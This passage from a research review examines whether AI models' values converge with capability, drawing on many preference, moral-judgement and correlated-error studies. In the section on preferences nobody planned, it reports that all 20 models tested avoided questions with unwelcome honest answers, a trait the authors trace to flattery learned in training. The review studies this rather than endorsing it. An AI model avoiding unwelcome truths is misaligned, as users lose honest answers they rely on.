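A weak model's answers might also be inconsistent because it has no settled preferences. The low similarity between weak models would then be real, but it would not be a disagreement about values. As models improved, they would acquire similar values for the first time, as children in the same town gradually learn its customs. This would not be convergence, because the models would not have started with different values.

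More capable models may also agree because they understand the outcomes better. One of the 500 outcomes is that the Federal Reserve raises interest rates by 2% to combat inflation. A model that doesn't know what the Federal Reserve does can hardly have a sensible preference about this. Two models that learn the same economics could give the same answer without any change in what they ultimately care about.

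Mazeika and colleagues raise a related difficulty. They never told the models what to assume about the rest of the world. If a model already believes that doctors can cure cancer, it may give a low utility to the news that cancer has been cured, while a model without this false belief gives it a very high one. The two models would then appear to value health differently when their disagreement is about what medicine can already do. The researchers say they saw little distortion from this in practice, but acknowledge that giving every model the same background assumptions would strengthen their conclusion about convergence.

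### One model, several sets of preferences

The similarity between two models' stated values may also depend on what the models are doing when researchers ask about them. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) gave five models the same choices in five settings. In the neutral setting, the model only answered the question, as in the earlier study. In the others, it made the choice as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script. The choices involved 50 outcomes, including saving lives in seven parts of the world, saving animals, receiving money and preventing the AI's own shutdown.

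A model's rankings in any two settings had an average correlation of 0.96, but about 61% of the outcomes changed rank by a statistically significant amount between at least two settings. The correlation can stay high despite these changes because some outcomes are so much better than others. A model that always ranks a cure for Alzheimer's disease near the top and nuclear war at the bottom can reorder many of the outcomes in between and still have highly correlated rankings.

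The same caution applies to comparisons between models. Mazeika and colleagues' list includes a kayak and an asteroid that devastates the Earth. Two models could have very similar utilities overall because they agree on easy comparisons like this one, yet disagree about how to weigh one group's lives against another's.

Exchange rates, or how much of one thing a model would give up for another, were much less stable than rankings. For a typical pair of outcomes, the highest exchange rate across the five settings was 2.47 times the lowest. For six of the seven regions, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one death when it was writing a school essay. It did so for two regions when writing a video script and for none in the other three settings.

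Trhlik and colleagues also had the models compare 15 countries on qualities such as beauty, "vibes" and democracy. All five models leaned more toward rich Western countries in the neutral setting than they did on average, and more toward poorer countries when writing a video script. A study that uses only bare questions may therefore find agreement that disappears in other settings. But the models all shifted in the same direction, so their responses to the setting were partly shared too.

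The researchers suggest that more capable models are more sensitive to the setting. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest number of statistically significant changes in rank, and Llama 8B, the smallest model, had the fewest. However, the average outcome moved about as far for Llama (2.7 places) as for Claude (2.6), so Claude's changes may have reached significance more often because its answers were less noisy. Exchange rates fit the suggestion better, since they typically varied by a factor of 3.68 for Claude and 1.69 for Llama. Five models are too few to show whether capability makes preferences less stable.

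It is also unclear whether a change of setting alters the models' preferences or their guesses about what the user wants, and Trhlik and colleagues did not try to distinguish the two. A student, for example, may write more cautiously for her teacher than for Reddit without changing her mind.

### Closer to people

If capable models are growing more alike, they may be converging on ordinary human opinion. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (Takemoto, 2026) tested this using the Moral Machine, an experiment that collected 40 million decisions from people around the world about whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash.

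Takemoto gave up to 10,000 of these dilemmas to 75 versions of AI models. The dilemmas varied in nine factors, such as the number of people at risk, their ages, and whether they were crossing legally. Takemoto calculated how much each factor changed the probability that a model would spare someone, then compared each model's nine numbers with those for the human participants as a whole.

Larger models were closer to the human profile. The distance D fell with model size S according to

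D ∝ S^(−0.10)

so a model ten times as large was about 21% closer, and one a thousand times as large was about half as far away. The trend held within the main families of models, and size accounted for about half of the variation in distance. Takemoto had to rely on published estimates for the sizes of proprietary models, because their developers do not disclose them.

As models get closer to the human profile, they have less room to differ from one another, since two models that are each a distance D from it can be at most 2D apart. But they could still lie on opposite sides of it, with one giving age more weight than people do and the other less. Takemoto also found that large models were less scattered around the trend, and acknowledged that this could mean either that they were converging on one moral profile or only that each was becoming more consistent.

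A model can match people's choices more closely without being morally better. People's choices about whom the car should spare also depend on the characters' social status, gender and physical fitness. Many moral philosophers would say that these traits should make no difference, so a model that ignored them would differ more from people for a good reason.

### Further from people

Other researchers have found the opposite trend. In *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, Kirgis (2025) asked 21 models to rate how wrong 116 acts were, from 0 to 4, and compared their ratings with those of a representative sample of Americans. The acts included a teenager laughing at an amputee and an employee joking with competitors about his company's bad year.

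The models tended to judge cruelty, unfairness and restrictions on liberty more harshly than Americans did, and to be more lenient about disloyalty, disobedience and impurity. For almost every developer, the larger and more capable models were further from the human average. Kirgis judged this trend from a two-dimensional plot summarizing the ratings, so the result is less precise than Takemoto's. The models also clustered by developer, and OpenAI's formed a particularly distinct group.

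*Do LLMs Have Values?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared 106 models with about 95,000 World Values Survey respondents on ten broad values, including tradition, security, kindness to others and independence. The average distance between people was 0.527. The leading closed models' average distance from the average person was 87% greater than that, while the open models', which were mostly smaller, was 43% greater.

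But the closed models varied widely. Doubao 1.5 was barely beyond the yardstick, at 0.536, and Claude Opus 4.6 was at 0.608, while Gemini 2.5 Pro was at 1.505. OpenAI's models also did not move steadily away from people as they improved: GPT-3.5 Turbo was at 1.079, GPT-4o at 0.952, GPT-4.1 at 1.027 and GPT-5 at 0.974.

Zhang and colleagues say the advanced models converged on a concentrated core of values, yet the distances they list range more widely for closed models than for open ones. They distinguish how extreme a model's values are from how consistently it expresses them and how close they are to people's. Training can make a model more consistent without bringing its values closer to those of people or other models. In their data, successive versions within a model family had different value profiles, which would be surprising if models' values steadily converged as capability grew.

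### Why do the studies disagree?

| | What the models did | Whom they were compared with | As capability rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takemoto | Chose whom a self-driving car should spare | Participants worldwide, mostly Western | Closer |
| Kirgis | Rated how wrong 116 acts were | A representative sample of Americans | Further |
| Zhang and colleagues | Answered questions about ten broad values | World Values Survey respondents | Further on average, with large exceptions |

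Differences between the human samples probably explain part of the conflict. The Moral Machine was open to anyone online, so it attracted people interested in dilemmas about self-driving cars. A representative sample of Americans includes many people who care strongly about loyalty and authority and would not visit such a website. The same model's values could easily be close to those of the first group and far from those of the second.

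The kind of question matters too. As models become more decisive, they will tend to move closer to people on moral choices where people mostly agree, and further away where people are divided. For example, people might usually save humans rather than pets, so that species changes the chance of being spared by 60 percentage points. A model that answers at random has an effect of 0 and is 60 points from people, while one that always saves the human has an effect of 100 and is only 40 points away. On another factor, people might be nearly evenly split, with an effect of 10 points. The random model is then only 10 points from people, while a model that always sides with the slight majority is 90 points away.

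Russo (2025) found in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* that, across 1,618 real dilemmas, models reproduced human judgements well only when most people agreed, and the match became much worse as disagreement increased. The models also appealed to a narrower range of values than people did.

The studies also cover different ranges of ability. Takemoto's smallest model had only 0.27 billion weights, and models that small may give nearly random answers. Their answers would move closer to people's just by becoming sensible. Kirgis tested mostly large commercial models, which could already answer sensibly. Perhaps models first approach human opinion as they learn to understand the questions, then move away as developers shape them into assistants. Nobody has yet shown this by following one set of models through both stages on the same questions.

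Two studies based on the same moral theory also reached opposite results. Kirgis based the ratings on moral foundations theory, which sorts moral concerns into categories such as care, fairness and loyalty. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work by Abdulhai and colleagues, who also used the theory and found that larger models matched human moral and political values more closely. The two studies may have used different models and human comparison groups.

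*Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon and Centa Strahovnik, 2026) compared people's and models' judgements on 500 moral questions, along with the reasons they gave. The models often reached the same verdict as most people but put different weight on considerations such as harm, respect and keeping promises, so even a close match in verdicts can be a misleading sign of shared values.

Being far from average opinion does not show that models reason badly, since early abolitionists were far from it too. The change that Kirgis found, toward care and fairness and away from loyalty and authority, resembles the historical trend that Huemer takes as evidence of moral truth. But developers could produce the same change by rewarding models for being kind and even-handed. Kirgis suggests that models may be lenient about disloyalty because loyalty often conflicts with honesty, which developers deliberately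 encourage. The clustering by developer also fits an explanation based on training better than the idea that capable models are all discovering the same moral truths, which should not depend on which company trained a model.

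## Do AI models that agree in words also act alike?

AI models seem to agree less in what they do than in what they say. When 10 models answered multiple-choice dilemmas, their priorities were almost identical. In another experiment, 20 models had to start whichever job they picked, and a typical pair's preferences correlated at only about 0.5. The two experiments used different models and measured different things, which may explain part of the gap.

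### Ten models and 47 people

Huang and colleagues began with 3,000 Reddit posts asking for advice. For each post, GPT-4o and Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 each wrote ten responses, one for each of ten basic values such as security, tradition and power. In one post, a mother is upset that her son's father didn't consult her before planning to take the boy to a bouncy castle at his new partner's house. She could insist on being consulted, propose a meeting, focus on the fun her son will have, or appeal to family traditions. The researchers arranged the responses into 15,000 four-option questions and counted how often each model chose each value.

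The researchers also put some of the questions to 55 Americans and kept the 47 who passed attention checks. Correlations between pairs of people ranged from −0.79 to 0.98, compared with at least 0.99 for every pair of models.

People probably differ more than these models, but the comparison exaggerates the gap. Each person answered about 107 questions, so any one value was on offer about 43 times. Someone who would choose it a quarter of the time in the long run should pick it about 11 times, but luck could easily make that 5 or 16. Nine of the models answered all 15,000 questions five times (Grok-4 answered a tenth as many), so luck hardly affected their profiles. People were also inconsistent, repeating their answer only 69% of the time when a few questions came up again with the options reordered. The profiles of two people with the same priorities could therefore have correlated well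 below 1.

The design of the questions may also have raised the correlations between models. Each profile has only ten numbers, so two or three values that every model favors or avoids can produce a very high correlation. GPT-4o and Qwen-2.5, which wrote the response options, may have made some values sound wiser than others. If the options expressing power tended to sound domineering, almost any sensible adviser would avoid them. Four of the models showed no general preference between GPT-4o's options and Qwen-2.5's, but both sets could share the same bias. Having people write the options would help to settle this.

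The models' average profile also correlated at 0.99 with the average profile of the 47 people. Averaging cancels much of the chance variation and many of the differences between people, so the models can match the average closely even though individuals are often far from it. Correlation also doesn't measure how strongly anyone holds a preference. Huang and colleagues found that the models had the same order of priorities as people but held them more strongly. If the wording made some options more attractive, it would have pulled people and models in the same direction.

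This match makes it harder to argue that the models reasoned their way to moral truth, because 47 Americans would, on average, have to have reached it already.

### Ratings, choices and free answers

The models and the people also filled in a standard questionnaire, rating how well 40 short descriptions fitted them. These ratings correlated with their choices in the dilemmas at only 0.32 for the models and 0.41 for the people. The models agreed with one another in the dilemmas and mostly agreed on the questionnaire, where Gemini's average correlation with the others was 0.70 and all the remaining pairs were above 0.85. But the priorities they shared on the questionnaire were a poor guide to those they shared in the dilemmas.

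Part of the gap may come from comparing general self-descriptions with particular dilemmas. *STONIC* (Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues, 2026) tested models on the same situations in three ways, by having them rate each response alone, choose between responses, and write their own answers. Across the 17 model versions with complete data, the median correlation between a model's value profiles from ratings and from choices was 0.73, but the median between ratings and written answers was 0.43. The lower figure is less reliable because other AI models judged which values the written answers expressed, and these judges often disagreed.

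In one case, GLM-4.7 gave its highest rating to a response about support and financial advice, but then chose a different response in all eight head-to-head comparisons. When it wrote its own answer, it focused on legal options, safety and regaining control. Each test alone would suggest different priorities.

### When models have to do the work

All these choices were hypothetical, and the models had nothing to do once they had made them. Wang and colleagues gave 20 models pairs of questions and made them answer the one they chose. They also offered pairs of professional tasks from nine sectors of the economy, and the models had to begin the one they picked. (The researchers cut the work short to save money, but the models did not know this when they chose.)

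The models broadly agreed about which types of question they preferred, favoring troubleshooting and explaining concepts and avoiding product recommendations and ethical judgments. The median rank correlation between pairs of models was 0.79 across the ten types of question, but only 0.53 across the nine sectors. Scientific and technical work was generally popular, while real estate and retail were not. A few pairs had almost unrelated or slightly opposite sector preferences.

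Averaging raised these figures too. The median correlation was 0.63 for individual questions and 0.46 for individual tasks, but those figures are also noisier because each question or task appeared in only a few comparisons. Some models also chose largely by position. Llama 3.3 70B favored the first task listed by odds of about 257 to 1, so very few of its choices could reveal what it preferred. Correcting for position bias cannot recover that missing information, so the true agreement about tasks may be higher than 0.46.

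Models of similar capability also tended to share task preferences. Wang and colleagues suggest that developers may train strong and weak models differently, or that some preferences appear only with greater capability. Either would explain the pattern even if no model had reconsidered its values.

The models diverged most clearly when they had tools and free time. When asked to write about anything they liked, they produced 400 essays, 84% of which an AI model classified as "contemplative". Memory and attention were the most common subjects. But when the same models could use a computer and the web, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to make mathematical visualizations, while GPT 5.4 read astronomy news. Some weaker models got confused by the tools and quit early, so differences in skill account for some of the divergence.

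### Preferences that nobody planned

Wang and colleagues argue that training objectives do not easily explain many of the shared preferences. For example, when models could choose between a shorter and a longer version of the same task, they were more likely to pick the shorter one if the work was tedious, such as putting words in alphabetical order, than if it was creative, such as writing metaphors. This difference was larger in more capable models. Developers are unlikely to want this, since many customers use AI to avoid tedious work.

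The models also preferred "leisure" questions to almost any question that people had actually asked. The researchers wrote the leisure questions by taking essays that models had produced freely and working backward to questions the essays might answer. Models therefore chose the same subjects in two different settings, but this is less surprising than it sounds, because the questions were based on what models already liked to write about.

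All 20 models avoided questions whose honest answer the user would not want to hear. The pooled estimates imply that a model choosing between two otherwise similar questions would pick the more uncomfortable one only about 14% of the time. Wang and colleagues suspect that human feedback taught earlier models to flatter users, and that this tendency persists in current models as avoidance of uncomfortable questions. If so, the models share this fault because they were trained in similar ways.

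If Wang and colleagues are right that nobody intended these preferences, deliberate instruction didn't cause the agreement, but side effects of similar training still might have. For example, people often complain about tedious work in their writing, and models might pick up the attitude from it. Few people, by contrast, would expect good reasoning to lead to a dislike of real estate work.

### Preferences that fail as incentives

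If models really want the outcomes they rank highly, we might expect them to work harder for those outcomes. Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested this with seven models in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*. They first had each model choose between two outcomes at a time, such as saving the lives of people of different nationalities or adopting different policies. Like Mazeika and colleagues, they estimated a utility for each outcome. The estimates predicted 94% of held-out choices, so the preferences were highly consistent.

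Each model then wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures, and translations for an imaginary competition. The instructions said that if the model's entry won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome. That outcome came from the top third of the model's own ranking in one version and from the bottom third in the other. Three AI judges compared the two entries without knowing what outcomes were at stake. The researchers also tried other changes to the instructions.

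| Version of the instructions | Compared with | Share of comparisons won |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome the model ranked high | Outcome it ranked low | 51.2% |
| Added appeal to do excellent work | No appeal | 76.8% |
| "You are a world-class" writer or translator | "You are a skilled" one | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome | No outcome mentioned | 40.5% |

The models did not write better essays for outcomes they preferred. Their work was no better in a contest to save 1,000 human lives than in one with nothing at stake. The appeal for excellent work shows that they could have done better and that the judges would have noticed. Letting the models reason before writing made no difference.

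Equal effort doesn't always show indifference, since a surgeon may like some patients more than others and operate equally well on all of them. But a surgeon who did better work when told to try hard, and no better when told that a thousand lives depended on it, would not seem to care much about those lives. The models may also not have treated any sponsor as real. That would explain why the good outcomes had no effect, but not why the harmful ones lowered the quality of their work. Zhou and Ackerman chose harmful causes that developers had probably trained the models to reject, and that training may have caused the drop.

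Stated preferences predict some behavior. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) had five models rank 72 entities and then, in separate conversations, advise users which of two to donate to. The preference scores correlated with the advice at 0.94 to 0.98. When the researchers removed measures that discouraged refusals, the models also refused more often to give advice involving entities they liked less. The researchers then told the models that correct answers on a reading test would earn money for one of the entities. Two models did slightly better for entities they preferred, but one did slightly worse and two showed no clear effect. On longer tasks that required the models to act as agents, the researchers found no effect.

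The strong link between a model's preferences and its advice is not very surprising, because asking a model where to send money is close to asking what it prefers. The link still matters in practice, since millions of people ask models for advice. A model that values some nationalities above others might translate equally well for everyone and still steer donations toward those nationalities. Zhou and Ackerman's result is therefore less reassuring about biased preferences than they suggest. But it weakens the inference that capable models with similar utilities have similar goals, because two models could rank 500 outcomes identically without either acting to bring about the ones it ranks highest.

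### Fairness and risk

Games with money or shared resources offer another way to compare what models say with what they do. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) had models play three games in which their own payoff could conflict with other players' payoffs, equality or the environment. Preferences estimated from 15 standard tests did not consistently predict how the models played, but those estimated from one game helped predict choices in the others. Models may therefore have fairly steady ways of acting that the usual tests miss, and those tests could also miss differences between models.

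In *What Do LLMs Want?* (Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026), most models split a sum of money about equally with another party who had no power to refuse. When the researchers disguised the same decision, for instance as a currency exchange, the models kept more for themselves. Some models mentioned the economics literature on such games in their written reasoning, so they may have been repeating a well-known result as much as showing a concern for fairness.

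Models can also share the direction of a preference and differ in its strength. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, asked 12 models to choose between investments with different expected returns μ and standard deviations σ, which measure how widely the returns vary. They assumed that a model values an investment at

μ − β(σ² + μ²)

where a larger β means a stronger dislike of risk. All 12 models were averse to risk, but β varied almost fourfold, from 0.0031 to 0.0114. Consider a choice between a return of 6% with a standard deviation of 10% and a return of 11% with a standard deviation of 30%. With its estimated β of 0.007, GPT-4o would value the two at about 5.0 and 3.9 and take the safer one. GPT-4o mini, with a β of 0.004, would value them at about 5.5 and 6.9 and take the riskier one. Buchanan and Foster also retrained a small Llama model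 to have a chosen level of risk aversion, and its choices closely matched the target. At least in that model, the attitude to risk was easy to change without any argument about how much risk is reasonable.

Sun, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, compared six models with 100 people at flying a simulated drone, assessing patients and investing. They measured how boldly each acted at a given level of perceived danger. Five of the models ranked in the same order from most cautious to boldest in all three tasks, but the sixth, Grok 4, was the boldest at flying the drone and the most cautious at the other two. Models with similar scores on standard benchmarks had different attitudes to risk, so greater capability does not seem to have led them to agree on how much risk to take.

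The six models still fell within a much narrower band than the people did. Sun and colleagues think this is because training on feedback from many people pushes models toward an average attitude. That may be right, but a sample of six will usually span a narrower range than a sample of a hundred. A fairer test would repeatedly draw six people at random and see how often they were as close together as the models.

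## How much of the agreement comes from shared training?

Shared training probably explains much of the agreement among AI models, but nobody has measured how much. The best evidence comes from experiments in which researchers trained the same model on different data, or different models on the same data, and compared the models' opinions. Shared mistakes are also useful evidence, because the truth can't explain why two models give the same wrong answer.

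### Models with different teachers

Researchers can choose what AI models learn from, which nobody could do for G. A. Cohen's fellow students. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) trained copies of four base models, two from Meta and two from Alibaba, on each of two popular collections of example answers. WildChat contains real conversations between people and a chatbot, while Alpaca contains computer-generated practical tasks. During training, the researchers asked the models 550 questions across 11 topics, including "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?", and had GPT-4o judge whether each answer took a side.

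Training the smallest model, a version of Llama 3, on WildChat raised the probability of a neutral answer on immigration by 38 percentage points. The probability came close to its peak within the first tenth of the training. A copy trained on Alpaca became only 1 point more likely to give a neutral answer but 15 points more likely to support immigration. Both datasets changed the models' opinions without lowering their scores on standard tests of ability.

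Models from both companies became more neutral after training on WildChat. Two companies that train on similar examples could therefore produce models that agree even if neither model has considered an argument. Bhatia and colleagues think the neutrality probably comes from a third company's model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which wrote the chatbot's side of the WildChat conversations and often declined to take sides.

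Developers usually follow the example answers with preference training, in which a model sees pairs of answers and learns to write more like the one raters preferred. With a standard collection of pairs, this stage changed the models' stances much less than the example answers did, because the preferred and rejected answers expressed nearly the same values. When the researchers built pairs that differed in their values, preference training did change the models' stances, and the result depended on the training algorithm. Similar human feedback may therefore produce similar opinions only when raters choose between answers that express different values.

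Post-training pushes different models in different directions. *Whose Norms?* (2026) compared base models with their finished versions on cases where a cultural norm conflicts with someone's personal preference. Post-training made Llama considerably more willing to let people follow their preferences, and Qwen slightly more so, but it moved DeepSeek and Mistral toward following the norm. Developers could stress either respect or the user's freedom and still say they had trained a helpful assistant.

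### What pretraining supplies

Models from different developers share some moral concepts before post-training begins. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* compared base and post-trained versions of Llama, Qwen and Mistral models. The base models, trained only to predict ordinary human writing, already represented five kinds of moral concern, including care, fairness and loyalty, as separate patterns of internal activity. Post-training altered these patterns in ways that varied between model families.

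This supports the idea that overlapping text gives models a common moral vocabulary, but it doesn't show that they get common priorities from it. An anthropologist can learn to distinguish loyalty from fairness exactly as villagers do and still disagree with them about which matters more.

Models may also pick up human failings from their training text. *Principled Under Pressure* (2026) reports that an incentive slightly widened the gap between what the model OLMo-3 judged right and what it chose to do. The gap was present after the first stage of post-training, and the base model showed a similar one. The researchers treat the base model's result as only descriptive, because they had to test it in a format that gives misleading results for chat models. Still, human writing is full of people who know what they ought to do and do something else, so it would not be surprising if a model learned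 that pattern early.

### Written rules, copied answers and release decisions

Companies' written rules could make models agree if the companies want similar things. Most of them sell assistants to the same kinds of customers and worry about the same kinds of scandal. But their models also differ in ways that suggest each company made its own choices. Models' moral ratings clustered by developer in Kirgis's study, and models from four companies diverged on many of the difficult requests that Zhang, Sleight and colleagues wrote. Neither result separates the effect of the rules from the effect of the data. A researcher could separate them by training copies of one base model on two companies' rules and keeping everything else the same.

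Copying can leave clearer traces. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found that a model from Google and one from a company called Writer chose the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong. The researchers know of no public link between the two models, but it is hard to imagine such a close match without some common source.

Selection is the hardest route to study because companies rarely publish the versions they reject. Suppose five companies each train 20 versions of a model, and a quarter of the versions refuse to take sides on abortion. If every company releases one that refuses, the five public models will agree completely because of selection, even though three quarters of the 100 versions produced by training take a side.

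### Sharing mistakes

Kim and colleagues measured how often models make the same mistake on multiple-choice questions. They examined 71 models' answers to about 14,000 questions, each with one right option and three wrong ones. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the wrong options. For a larger set of 349 models, tested mostly on questions with ten options, the figure was 42%, compared with about 13% by chance.

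More accurate models shared more of their mistakes, even when they came from different companies. In the smaller collection, having the same developer was associated with only about 2 points more agreement on wrong answers. Two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13 points more often than an average pair.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend among 130 models with a different measure. Two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions, so a fair measure has to subtract the agreement that accuracy alone produces. Theirs is

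κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

where the expected agreement is that of two unrelated models with the same accuracy. If each question has four options, two models that are 90% accurate should agree about 81.3% of the time by chance. If they actually agree 90% of the time, κ is about 0.46. (The full version also counts how much probability each model gives to every option.) Goel and colleagues compared each model only with models of similar ability from other developers, and κ still rose with capability. The trend was stronger among models that had been through post-training, which suggests that post-training contributes to it.

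Shared mistakes can also come from the question. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took onto the ark, many people say two, although the ark was Noah's. They can make this mistake without having learned it from the same source. Similarly, strong models may make the same mistakes because they miss only the questions whose wrong answers are most tempting. But Goel and colleagues found that answers were only slightly more similar on harder questions, so difficulty probably explains little of the trend.

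Errors in the answer key could explain more of the agreement. Suppose the key is wrong on 4 questions in 100, and any two models give the same wrong answer on a third of the questions they both really get wrong. Two strong models are both marked wrong on 8 questions, including 4 on which they both gave the true answer. They will seem to make the same mistake 67% of the time. Two weak models that are both marked wrong on 30 questions, including 2 on which they were both really right, will match only 38% of the time. The strong models would then look more prone to shared mistakes partly because they know more. Someone would have to check a sample of the shared mistakes by hand to find out how often this happens.

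### Forecasts and copies

Three leading models also made similar errors when they predicted real events. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of "yes" on 568 questions from the forecasting website Metaculus. The events had already been decided, but the questions did not reveal the outcomes. Spiro defined an error as the forecast minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). Each pair of models' errors correlated at between 0.74 and 0.82, and removing questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training made little difference. Spiro concludes that the models work like "a single oracle with noise".

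That conclusion is too strong, because forecasters who have nothing in common can also have highly correlated errors. Imagine two people predicting coin tosses. Each says 50%, plus or minus a random amount with a standard deviation of 20 points. Their forecasts are unrelated, but every toss surprises them both in the same direction. The outcomes have a variance of 0.25 and each person's noise has a variance of 0.04, so their errors correlate at

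0.25 / (0.25 + 0.04) ≈ 0.86

This is higher than any of the correlations between the three models. Spiro notes that human forecasters' errors typically correlate at only 0.1 to 0.3, but that range comes from other research. A fair comparison would use the same questions and the same definition of error.

The models' tendency to overestimate is better evidence that they have something in common. All three gave "yes" too high a probability, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. They may have learned this from people, who write far more about things that might happen than about things that won't. On questions that closed before ChatGPT appeared, human forecasters' errors varied across five topics much as the models' did (a correlation of 0.87). But the correlation was −0.28 on later questions, and five topics are too few to conclude much.

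Copies of a single model are even less independent. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) had ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B bet on which of two answers was true for questions from a test about common misconceptions. The copies' errors correlated at 0.70, so by the effective-number formula the ten were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. Together they were right 67.6% of the time, while one copy alone was right 70.2%. Forty copies did no better. Among models from four families, errors correlated at 0.40, so ten such models would be equivalent to about 2.2 independent forecasters.

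Begin and colleagues also found that preference training raised the correlation between copies from 0.56 to 0.80 in a model with 8 billion weights, and from 0.47 to 0.75 in one with 70 billion. They conclude that preference training makes AI forecasters a monoculture. But the correlation between copies mainly shows how consistently one model answers, since copies that always give the same answer are always right or wrong together. Making the model choose its words less randomly also raised the correlation, from 0.54 to 0.85. To show that preference training makes rival companies' models more alike, researchers would have to compare different models with each other before and after it.

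None of these experiments measured values, but they show that the number of models giving an answer is a poor measure of how many independent opinions support it. If ten models rank honesty above loyalty, that might be only slightly stronger evidence than the same ranking from one or two models.

### The Artificial Hivemind dispute

No metaphor for time is objectively the best, so truth can't explain why models choose the same one. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) asked 25 models to write a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and most of the answers compared time to a river. They also gave the models 99 other open-ended requests and used another AI model to score how similar the responses were. On average, responses from different models had a similarity of 0.71 to 0.82, where 1 is a perfect match. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o used some of the same phrases to advertise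 a phone case. Jiang and colleagues mention shared data and contamination from other models' outputs as possible causes, but leave the question open.

In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue that these scores exaggerate the similarity. The earlier researchers had compared them only with scores for responses to unrelated requests, which are typically about 0.11. Those responses would differ anyway, as a blurb for a new religion differs from an explanation of what extra oxygen would do to the air. Two answers to the same request share a topic, a format and much of their vocabulary, even if one compares time to a river and the other to a thief. Such pairs typically scored 0.70 to 0.72.

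| Pairs of responses to the same request | Above 0.7 | Above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Different ideas, sorted by an AI model | 54% | 20% |
| Different ideas, sorted by a clustering program | 61% | 32% |
| All pairs, as Jiang and colleagues reported them | 81% | 61% |

Some excess similarity remains, since the pairs in the last row passed 0.8 two to three times as often as the other pairs. Part of that difference may be stylistic, because each pair in the last row came from a single model, while the other pairs came from a pool of many models.

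Schaeffer and colleagues also reject the earlier claim that the metaphors formed two groups, rivers and weavers. Of the responses that the original researchers shared with them, 90% mentioned a river and only 3% mentioned weaving, so the correction hardly makes the models look more varied.

Neither group has a reliable sample of human answers for comparison. People have compared time to a river since Heraclitus. If nine in ten people would do the same today, the models are repeating a human cliché. If only three in ten would, something in the models' training has narrowed their range of answers. Both explanations attribute the agreement to training, but to different stages of it.

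The models could also give other answers. When Schaeffer and colleagues told them to write as a poet known for startling imagery, the share of classifiable answers that used the most common idea fell from 48% to about 34%. A question without such an instruction seems to reveal the models' default answer. The same may be true of questions about values, since Trhlik and colleagues found that models' preferences shifted when the models were writing a school essay or a video script.

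### Do models agree because they describe the same world?

Models might grow alike because they all learn about the same reality. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that increasingly capable models are converging on a shared way of representing the world. The name comes from Plato's story of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of things outside. Text and photographs are like two sets of shadows, and a model that learns enough from either should come to represent the things that cast them.

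The researchers give three reasons to expect models to develop similar representations. The more tasks a representation has to serve, the fewer representations will work, so general-purpose models have less room to differ. Larger models are more likely to find the best representation, if there is one. And neural networks favor simple solutions, which should keep large models from each finding a different, complicated one.

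They also show how convergence could happen in a simplified world. Suppose that a model learns which things occur together, and represents things a and b so that their similarity is, up to a constant,

log [ P(a and b) / (P(a) × P(b)) ]

If dogs appear in 1% of scenes, leashes in 1%, and both in 0.5%, then they appear together 50 times as often as they would if they were independent (0.005/0.0001), and the natural logarithm of that ratio is about 3.9. A model trained on photographs of these scenes and a model trained on complete descriptions of them would arrive at the same number. The proof requires each kind of data to record everything about the scene, but real captions leave things out.

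To test the idea, Huh gave captioned pictures from Wikipedia to five vision models and the captions to 11 language models. Each model represents an input as a long list of numbers, so he could check whether pictures that were close together in a vision model had captions that were close together in a language model. The overlap grew with the models' capability. Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026) explains that comparing text with pictures is useful because models that learned from the same data could become alike by learning its quirks, but a vision model and a language model have no data in common. Alexei Efros, a critic at Berkeley, replies that the captions and pictures in this test contained very similar information by design. The overlap also reached only 0.16 out of a possible 1.

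Later researchers disagree about how much of the convergence is real. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found that common measures of similarity favor large models for reasons unrelated to what the models have learned about the world. Wider models use more numbers to represent each input, which raises some similarity scores even for unrelated models. Deeper models have more layers, so a researcher who reports the best match between any two layers has more chances to find a good one. To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the pairs of images and captions, so that a picture of a dog might be matched with a caption about a train, and measured how much similarity remained. After the correction, models still agreed about which inputs were close neighbors, but the growth in overall similarity with model size largely disappeared.

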